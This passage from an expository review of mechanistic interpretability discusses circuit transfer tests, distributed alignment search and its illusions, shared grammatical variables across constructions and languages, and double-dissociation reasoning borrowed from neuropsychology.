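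Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". They attribute it to ACDC's sequential pruning, in which removing one edge changes the effect of removing the next. When several edges are individually dispensable, a tiny difference between prompts can therefore determine which ones remain. Most edges found in only one condition were borderline on an independent measure of importance, and only 1–2% of them recurred in all three repetitions.

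The team also swapped activations without using the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's target. In models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. The model may already have found the answer by that layer, so the result shows that it represents the answer the same way across bands, but is weaker evidence that it reaches the answer the same way.

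The models' predictions settled later for rare words than for common ones. When the team decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final layer, the prediction settled about 80–90% of the way through the network for rare words and 60–70% for common ones. They don't know why there is a difference. The circuits showed the same delay as the full models, so a result can appear later in one condition than in another without needing a different circuit.

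### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in the small transformers described earlier, in which one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for answering from memory. Circuits found repeatedly for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were 58% accurate on the other rule. Guessing would give about 50%, because the researchers scored each rule's answer against the other's. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms as distinct as these, but competing mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

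The statistical power of the main experiment limits its conclusion. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The team found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to their ablation method, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points when they set activations to zero instead of using values from a corrupted prompt. But zeroing left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, though it was larger in those three models, at about 5 to 7 points. A slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

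A second discovery method, EAP-IG, selected quite different edges but gave a similar result, with an advantage of at most 4.6 points. The result was also similar on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. The edges shared by at least three conditions preserved essentially all of the circuits' accuracy on this task, and only one of the five models had a statistically reliable advantage on its own band (1.9 points).

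The way researchers test a circuit can hide differences of this kind. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation gave accuracy 22 points higher than edge-level evaluation in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where edge-level evaluation gave about 12%. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. The comparison of the name and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium also used whole heads, so the high overlap doesn't show that the heads have the same connections in both tasks.

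The experiment covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of change to the prompts. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt at once, so the circuits for rare and common words would still transfer if they used the same edge at different positions. The tests would not detect a difference if the two kinds of word relied on different features inside the same component.

### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

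Rai and colleagues studied the opposite error, mistaking several mechanisms for one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition ("10 + 50 =") and another for entity binding, in which the model has to recall which items belong together. For example, a prompt might put the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then stop before naming what box D contains, which the model should complete with "medicine". They then used 600 prompts, half from each task, to look for a third circuit. Each circuit contained the 5% of edges with the highest attribution scores.

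| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit worked well on the other task, but the mixed circuit was faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit seems to be largely the two original circuits combined. Network 4 in the earlier worked example would give the same result, because a circuit containing both of its separate units would be perfectly faithful to both behaviours. A highly faithful circuit contains enough to produce the answers, but it may not produce them all in the same way.

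The mixed circuits were faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG. With a cruder attribution method, they were faithful to both in seven of nine. One exception was addition and entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on the first task but only 0.08 on the second. So a circuit search can merge two mechanisms, but doesn't always.

### Variants of a single task

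A dataset for one task might unintentionally contain such a mixture. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of name. They ran transfer tests in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing only variants that differed in one respect.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
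|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Seven pairs failed in both directions. Three of them, one in each of the three models, came from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2, the shortfalls in the two directions were 0.27 and 0.13, against a threshold of 0.04. Three other pairs involved the position of the item in an eight-item list. The evidence is weaker for some of the seven. For questions about the fourth and eighth items in Qwen, the smaller shortfall was 0.059, just above the threshold of 0.053.

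The noise threshold also leaves out variation from the choice of prompts used to *find* the circuit, since it covers only the choice of test prompts. When Rai and colleagues found two circuits for one variant from separate halves of its prompts, the overlap was only 0.58. If those two circuits also differ slightly in faithfulness, a shortfall just above the threshold may come from the search rather than the model. Finding each variant's circuit several times would show how often this happens.

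### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Standard discovery methods average each edge's attribution score over all the prompts before selecting edges, so prompts that use different mechanisms end up contributing to one circuit. Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts first:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
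3. Compress each list to 20 numbers and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

When the prompts came from several tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2, for example, it sorted a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, four of names and three of sequences. The circuits for the name groups scored close to zero on almost all the sequences, and vice versa. Circuits from randomly chosen groups worked on both tasks.

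The results within single tasks were less clear. The team set the number of groups because the algorithm's own rule produced too many. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, at least 87% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant. But the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them for only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed some division for two. For the other pairs, groups based on attribution were not consistently more informative than random ones.

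A clean separation of prompts doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms either. In Llama, the algorithm perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words. But the symbolic circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 on verbal sums, where the verbal circuit scored 0.97. The verbal circuit scored 0.90 on symbolic sums, where the symbolic circuit scored 0.93. Prompts can therefore have different attribution patterns even when their circuits are interchangeable, just as the circuits in the copying task were interchangeable despite having different edges. For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses and check them with transfer tests.

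### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The studies agree where they tested similar behaviour. Completing a repeated sequence is a copying task much like the one in the frequency experiment. All nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions.

Rai and colleagues' other changes could plausibly alter the computation. Word frequency doesn't affect what a model has to do to copy, but recalling the eighth item in a list may well involve something different from recalling the first. Most of the failures occurred in entity binding, which is unsurprising because *Mixing Mechanisms* had already found that models combine three mechanisms to recall which items belong together.

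The size of the edge overlap doesn't explain the difference. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37 and were nearly interchangeable. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48. These values aren't strictly comparable because the models and discovery methods differ, but they show that low overlap alone is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

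The two teams also treated shortfalls differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compared average accuracy on a circuit's own band with average accuracy on other bands, which hides an asymmetry. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, a difference this large might well count as one-way transfer.

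The asymmetry in the frequency experiment was probably due to circuit size. ACDC kept more edges for rare words, so those circuits included most of what was needed for common words. In the agreement task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Such an asymmetry can therefore arise because the search kept more of a shared mechanism in one condition than in the other.

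Rai and colleagues gave every circuit in a model the same number of edges, so size can't explain their 86 one-way results. They suggest that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's or partly overlap with it. Some of the results may instead come from the scoring rule. In Qwen, the circuit for two-item lists had a faithfulness of only 0.68 on eight-item lists, where the circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.06. The eight-item circuit scored 1.98 on two-item lists, which counts as successful transfer because only scores that are too low count as failures. But a score of 1.98 means that the circuit's advantage over the corrupted baseline was almost twice the full model's, so the circuit gets the right answer without behaving much like the model.

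A researcher who finds one-way transfer can measure it again at a range of circuit sizes. If the failure disappears once the weaker circuit has a few more edges, the search probably left out part of a common mechanism. If the failure persists until the circuit includes most of the other condition's edges, one condition more likely requires something extra. Counting a score far above 1 as a failure would also help.

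### Is there a single mechanism to find?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards for a good one. Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, so the team used networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

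They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found 25 interpretations that matched the neurons' activations exactly.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. They tested two:

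- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms give the right answer, but by different steps. In the first, "A or B" is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 when they are both 0. In the second, both steps are 0 for either input. So only the first algorithm distinguishes these two inputs on the way to the answer, and interchange interventions should reveal which algorithm the network uses. But both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons.

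Despite these results, the network has a definite way of working. Its weights and activations are fixed, and we can write down every calculation it performs. But a circuit simplifies that full description, and many simplifications pass the same tests. The frequency experiment suggests that this problem also occurs in larger networks, although its circuits preserved only most of the models' accuracy, while the 85 XOR circuits were perfect.

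Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that makes correct predictions or lets researchers control the network, even if others do so equally well. Another is to impose stricter criteria so that fewer explanations pass, and a third is to require support from several complementary kinds of evidence. The choice affects what it means for two behaviours to share a mechanism. If many circuits are valid for each behaviour, comparing one arbitrary circuit for each could suggest a difference even if both behaviours had exactly the same set of valid circuits.

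Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding at least three circuits per condition, or five in models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In their experiment this raised accuracy by about 5 points. The repeated circuits also provide a baseline. A difference between the circuits for two behaviours means little unless it exceeds the difference between circuits from two searches for the same behaviour.

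Even if transfer is perfect in both directions, the shared connections may carry different information for each behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which one name-mover head did the same general job in differently worded prompts but carried entirely different internal signals.

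## How can one show that two behaviours use the same internal variable?

To test whether shared components carry the same information for two behaviours, a researcher can take a value that the network computed for behaviour A, insert it into a run on behaviour B, and check whether B's output changes as expected for that value. This is an interchange intervention across behaviours. It works like the swap of h in network 1 of the worked example, except that the new value comes from a prompt for a different behaviour.

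### Swapping a value between two kinds of sentence

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", even though it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked", which is called a cleft, has the same structure, with "the boy" as the filler. A language model might handle both sentences with a single variable that records whether there is a filler that still needs a gap.

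Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, built sentence templates for testing this. With two of their sentences, the swap goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "I know who the man liked", the source. The verb already has its object, so the model should predict a full stop. Save the activation at "liked".
2. Run the model on "It was clear that the man liked", the base. This sentence has no filler, so the model should continue with an object such as "the boy".
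3. Run the base again, but at "liked" replace the part of the activation that supposedly carries the variable with the same part from the source.
4. Compare the predictions. If both constructions use the variable, the full stop should become more likely and "the boy" less likely.

Two more swaps make the test stricter. The first inserts the value from "I know that the man liked", which has no filler, into "It was the boy that the man liked". The model should then continue with another object, even though that would be ungrammatical. The second inserts the same value into "It was clear that the man liked". This should not change the prediction, because neither sentence has a filler. If it does, the swap is disturbing the model in some other way.

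How much the result shows depends on which part of the activation the researcher replaces in step 3. Replacing the whole activation at "liked" in a late layer would produce a full stop even if the two constructions had nothing in common up to that point. The swaps between rare and common words have the same weakness. But a single neuron may hold only a fraction of the variable.

### Learning which part carries the variable

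Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns a suitable part through training. It assumes that the variable occupies a few directions in activation space, which need not match individual neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a general description of the method. DAS first multiplies each activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles. It then takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and applies the inverse of R. Training searches for an R that puts the variable into those k coordinates.

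Boguraev and colleagues used the simplest version, with k = 1. Only one direction then matters, a vector **a** of length 1:

new activation = base + (source · **a** − base · **a**) × **a**

Suppose activations have two entries and **a** = (0.6, 0.8). The base is (1, −2), whose component along **a** is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The source is (5, 0), whose component is 3. The swap therefore adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (3.4, 1.2). This new activation has the source's value of 3 along **a** and keeps the base's component of −2 at right angles to **a**.

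During training, the network's own weights stay fixed and only the direction (or the rotation) changes. For each pair of prompts, the researcher works out what the answer should be if the variable had the source's value. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ log p(predicted answer | base prompt with the swap)

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs on which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

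DAS searches for a direction that produces the predicted answers, so finding one is weak evidence that two behaviours share anything. A researcher might train one direction on questions and another on clefts, and both might work even though they are unrelated. A stronger test is to train a direction on one behaviour and test it on the other without retraining. If the direction still works, it must capture something the two behaviours have in common. If it fails, the behaviours may use different variables, or the direction may have overfitted to the training sentences.

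### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

Boguraev and colleagues tested seven English constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" type | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked |
| Embedded question, "wonder" type | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked |
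| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked |

In one experiment, they trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. They did this in every layer at each position from the filler onwards, then kept the best layer for each position. Their score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap multiplies the odds of the continuation that fits the source, so 0 means no effect.

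They also tested the directions on two controls. The first was number agreement between subject and verb, which also links distant words but involves no filler. The second compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "Yesterday that boy liked" and "Last night some man ran". A direction that only encoded "no object comes next" should have worked on this control too. In single-clause sentences, the effect on held-out constructions was significantly larger than on either control at every position.

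Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person ("who") to a thing ("what"). The table shows average scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from the regression Boguraev and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same kind of filler | Held-out construction, same kind | Trained construction, other kind | Held-out construction, other kind |
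|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| "man" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| "liked" | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

At the verb, testing on a construction absent from the training set barely changed the score, but changing the kind of filler lowered it by about four points. At the filler, both changes lowered the score greatly. The model therefore doesn't seem to use a purely abstract variable for "there is a filler". Either the direction also contains information about what the filler is, or the model uses the variable together with such information.

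The lower scores at "the" and "man" are better evidence for a shared variable than the high scores at the verb. The model predicts the next word at the verb, so a direction there may be close to the final prediction of whether an object follows. A swap at "the" or "man" has to influence how the model later processes the verb. For these earlier positions, the agreement control is the useful comparison, because the sentences in the control with the two kinds of verb don't differ in any relevant way until the verb.

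In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on a single construction and tested it on the others. Transfer was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler, the same word order or the same kind of phrase around them. Transfer to pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. Pseudo-clefts continue with "was" where most of the other constructions end with punctuation, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely would not have produced this result.

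Common constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare ones tended to receive transfer from others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for similar but rarer ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from seven constructions, with frequencies counted in only 16,622 sentences. Frequency was only weakly related to transfer to other constructions, and relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to the unusual grammar of relative clauses, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result. Training models on text with altered frequencies would properly test whether frequency affects transfer.

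Clause boundaries weakened transfer too. The team applied directions trained on single clauses to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions remained effective up to "nurse", where the sentence still looks like a single clause, then lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered by "liked". The model may represent a filler whose gap has not yet appeared differently while another clause intervenes, or the directions may not suit verbs like "said", which never occurred in the training sentences.

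### Directions that activate an unused pathway

A swap can produce the predicted output in a way that the network never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it. It has three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2 × h2 + h3

Unit h3 carries the number to the output. Unit h1 also contains the number but has no connection to the output. Unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

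If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the value along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the swap had changed the number itself, but h3 is still 1. The swap transferred the difference between the prompts from h1, which has no effect on the output, to h2, which does.

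Such directions can exist in real MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in the indirect object identification task. They searched one MLP block and the residual stream after the same layer. According to the original circuit study, that MLP block contributes little to the task.

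| What they replaced | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

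A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. In the MLP block, the learned direction had a large effect, but replacing the entire activation did not shift the preference as intended. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed its disconnected part, which can't influence the block's output. Removing that part should not have mattered if the block supplied the variable. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, since its effect was similar to that of replacing the whole stream and the reduction was still 127.5% without the disconnected part.

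Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network partly supports the first objection, because rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the number. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a real transformer the same rotation would mix activations from separate components.

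They also consider the possibility that the MLP block contains the variable in two directions whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate. The dispute is partly about what counts as a representation, but the result of replacing the whole component still matters for deciding whether a behaviour normally *depends* on it.

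Testing on a second behaviour does not remove this problem, because the effect of an intervention on an unused pathway can also transfer. Suppose two tasks use the same mover heads to copy their answers. A direction that activates a dormant input to those heads could steer both tasks, though neither normally uses that input. The transfer would show that the tasks share the mover heads, but not that they share a variable where the swap was made. Boguraev and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at the output of whole transformer layers, a location that Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to illusions.

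### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to isolate the variable. Networks seem to encode some concepts in more complicated ways, so one might want to replace the rotation with a more flexible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this function is unrestricted, interchange interventions can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

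Roughly, the proof works because different inputs produce different activations, so an activation identifies its input. A flexible enough function can determine which prompts produced the two activations and construct a new activation that gives the required answer. The function then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

They showed that this can happen in practice with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again indirect object identification, and the variable was the order of the names. With a flexible function (a reversible neural network with eight layers), interchange intervention accuracy was near-perfect before the largest model's training began and remained so throughout, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a rotation, accuracy rose along with the model's performance and approached 100%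 only at the end of training.

In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, the kind of function also changed where the variable appeared to be. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was no longer easy to isolate there. Accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with the flexible function. A flexible function also reached over 80% accuracy when the network was untrained.

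Three controls address this objection, and a fourth deals with unused pathways:

| Control | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Test the alignment on a behaviour that was not used to train it | It memorised the training prompts or relies on details of one behaviour | Both behaviours respond to the same normally unused pathway |
| Repeat the training and the test on an untrained copy of the network | The alignment would succeed without anything the network has learned | The network has learned the variable but doesn't normally use it at this location |
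| Allow only rotations and a small number of dimensions | The alignment computes the answer itself with a complicated function | The network encodes the variable in a form that a rotation can't isolate |
| Replace the whole component, and remove the disconnected part of the direction | The effect comes from a pathway that is usually dormant | Backup components hide the contribution of the part under test |

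Sutter and colleagues found that an alignment had low accuracy on held-out prompts containing names that had not appeared in its training examples. A held-out *behaviour* is a harder test, because the kind of sentence can change as well as the words.

Restricting the alignment to rotations is harder to justify. Sutter and colleagues trust rotations intuitively, because rotations succeed more as the model learns, but say they can't justify this formally. Even a rotation was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so the rotation may also learn part of the task. Researchers should therefore compare the trained network's score with an untrained copy's score instead of with zero.

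The filler-gap study used held-out constructions and the most restricted alignment possible, a single direction. It doesn't report results for untrained Pythia models, which would be a useful control because several constructions contain "who" or "what", and even an untrained network gives different words different activations. Such differences could account for some of the transfer between questions, but not for transfer into clefts, where the filler is a phrase like "the boy". Held-out clefts responded better than held-out embedded questions.

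### The same grammar in two languages

Comparing languages can help separate a grammatical variable from the words that express it. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese, starting with indirect object identification, which works almost identically in both. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, the heads that were active in one language were usually active in the other (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English version of this task and an English past-tense task). Path patching showed that mostly the same heads detected the repeated name, inhibited it and copied the remaining one in both languages.

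Zhang and colleagues also found similar steps in two models each trained on only one of the languages, GPT-2 small and a Chinese model of the same architecture. These networks have no weights in common, so they can share at most an algorithm, and even that differed slightly. GPT-2 had negative name-mover heads, while the Chinese model had a head that suppressed the repeated name using information directly from the heads that detect repetition.

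The past-tense task tests a case where English and Chinese grammar differ. English needs "walked" after "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", whereas a Chinese verb keeps the same form. The team removed three groups of components from Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and recorded how the ranking of possible next words changed.

| Removed components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three copy heads | Past-tense verbs fell by 142 places on average | Verbs fell by 202 places on average |
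| Two past-tense heads | The right verb hardly moved, but its present-tense form rose by 83 places on average | The right verb rose by about 5 places on average |
| The last few MLP blocks | The right verb was the top answer on 18% of prompts instead of 58% | The right verb was the top answer on about 24% of prompts instead of 25% |

The model seems to use the same heads to copy the verb in both languages, and additional parts to mark the tense in English. The Chinese result for the MLP blocks is less certain than it looks, because the model rarely ranked the right verb first even when intact. These experiments also compare components rather than variables.

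Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for the variables themselves across 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for many languages. They trained sparse autoencoders to split the activations in the middle layer into features. For each grammatical concept in each language, such as number, gender or tense, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the activations, and selected the 32 features that most influenced it.

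For a given concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different grammatical values, such as "masculine" and "singular", shared on average only 14% of their multilingual features, so most of the overlap between languages can't come from features that matter for grammar in general.

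In Llama-3-8B, removing all features that were influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%. These results show that the probes depend on shared features, but a probe isn't part of the model, and it could detect information that the model doesn't use to choose words.

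Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. But for some concepts, changing a single feature was often not enough. They had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, and often set the feature far above its natural values, which sometimes produced nonsense. An interchange intervention partly avoids this problem because the inserted value comes from a real prompt.

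The study of fifteen languages described earlier transferred interventions between languages, so it gives more direct evidence of shared variables than overlapping heads or features do. Researchers could do the same for the name task in BLOOM. In GPT-2, the inhibition heads signal whether the first or the second name is repeated. One could take this signal from an English prompt that repeats the first name and insert it into a Chinese prompt that repeats the second. If BLOOM uses the signal in both languages, it should then choose the wrong name in Chinese.

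## What follows when damage impairs one behaviour and spares another?

Researchers use interchange interventions to look for something that two behaviours share. They can also look for evidence that two behaviours are separate by damaging part of a network and checking whether one behaviour fails while the other survives. This reasoning comes from the study of brain injuries.

### Single and double dissociation

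In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite result. Medler and colleagues (2005) give a classic example from patients with brain damage. Patients with damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Patients with damage to Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little.

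The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. According to Nick Chater and Giorgio Ganis, Tim Shallice argued in 1988 that double dissociations were especially valuable because they may reveal how the mind divides into modules.

The same reasoning applies to ablation. Suppose a network has two behaviours, A and B, and a researcher removes component X, restores it, and then removes component Y. The numbers are invented.

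| Condition | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 88% |
| X removed | 40% | 85% |
| Y removed | 87% | 35% |

If removing part X of a network impairs behaviour A but spares behaviour B, the reason might only be that A is harder. Both behaviours could depend on one resource, such as how precisely the network represents the words in the prompt. If removing X halves that precision, and A needs nearly all of it while B needs very little, then A collapses and B hardly changes.

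The result for Y rules out a single shared resource. Suppose that having more of the resource never makes either behaviour worse. A does better without Y than without X (87% against 40%), so removing Y must leave more of the resource than removing X does. But B does worse without Y than without X (35% against 85%), so removing Y must leave less of it. These conclusions contradict each other, so the behaviours must depend on at least two things that ablations can change separately.

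This argument works only because the results cross over. If removing Y had also lowered A to 30%, a single resource could explain all the results, because removing Y would simply have done more damage than removing X.

A stroke can impair *both* abilities even if their mechanisms are independent, because it damages whatever tissue it reaches and the two mechanisms may be neighbours in the brain. Plaut and Shallice discuss this possibility in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). Patients with this reading disorder confuse words with related meanings (reading "river" as "ocean") and nearly always also confuse words that look alike ("scandal" and "sandals"). Hinton and Shallice had found that damage to a small neural network produced both kinds of error, so the combination doesn't require two separate injuries.

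### A double dissociation without modules

Many researchers have taken a double dissociation as evidence that each ability has its own module. In their *Commentary on Thomas*, McClelland and Lupyan call this "the standard logic of neuropsychological interpretation" and reject its uncritical use. The best-known counterexample is in Plaut's *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995).

Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice". One known patient, CAV, had the opposite pattern. Under the standard logic, these opposite patterns imply that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word. Plaut studied a network that mapped a written word to its meaning and then the meaning to a pronunciation. No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words.

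The network had two kinds of connection. Feed-forward connections carried information from the spelling towards the meaning, and recurrent connections repeatedly adjusted this first estimate until the network settled on a known meaning. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in their commentary, concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because they had more semantic features. Abstract words had fewer, so they relied more on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words.

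The double dissociation therefore reflected a real division between two stages of processing in the network. Abstract and concrete words went through both stages, so labelling one stage "abstract" and the other "concrete" would have been a mistake.

An even simpler network can produce the same result. Suppose that two units x and y both equal 1, and that

yA = 3x + y, yB = x + 3y

Suppose units x and y both contribute to behaviours A and B, and a behaviour succeeds if its output is above 2. Both outputs are 4 in the intact network. Deleting x lowers A's output to 1 and B's to 3, so A fails and B survives. Deleting y does the reverse. Accuracy therefore shows a perfect double dissociation, although both units contribute to both behaviours. The only sign of the shared contribution is that the surviving output falls from 4 to 3. Researchers should therefore also report a continuous measure,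 such as the log-probability of the right answer.

Chance can also produce misleading dissociations. Plaut compared many lesions of the same size, and their effects varied enough for him to question conclusions drawn from single patients. Damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit, depending on which connections it removed. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that these were just the two tails of a bell curve. If a hundred random lesions impair A and B about equally on average, a few will impair A much more than B, and a few will do the reverse.

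A researcher who searches hundreds of attention heads for one that harms only A runs the same risk. Testing the chosen head on new prompts guards against a fluke in the first set, but the head might still be an extreme case within one continuous range. It helps to plot every head's effect on A against its effect on B. If the behaviours have separate mechanisms, many heads should affect one behaviour and barely affect the other. If the plot is a single cloud around the diagonal, the two most extreme heads are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

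Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and that researchers should judge each result on its merits. He thinks even a single dissociation can be informative if it conflicts with a particular theory. For example, some patients can still read most familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, which is hard to reconcile with some network models of reading.

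So a double dissociation with a crossover rules out the theory that A and B depend on the same parts to the same degree, but A and B may still share most of their mechanism. In artificial networks, researchers can also swap values into X and Y to find out what each contributes, or change the architecture and see whether one behaviour changes without the other.

### Grammar and reasoning in language models

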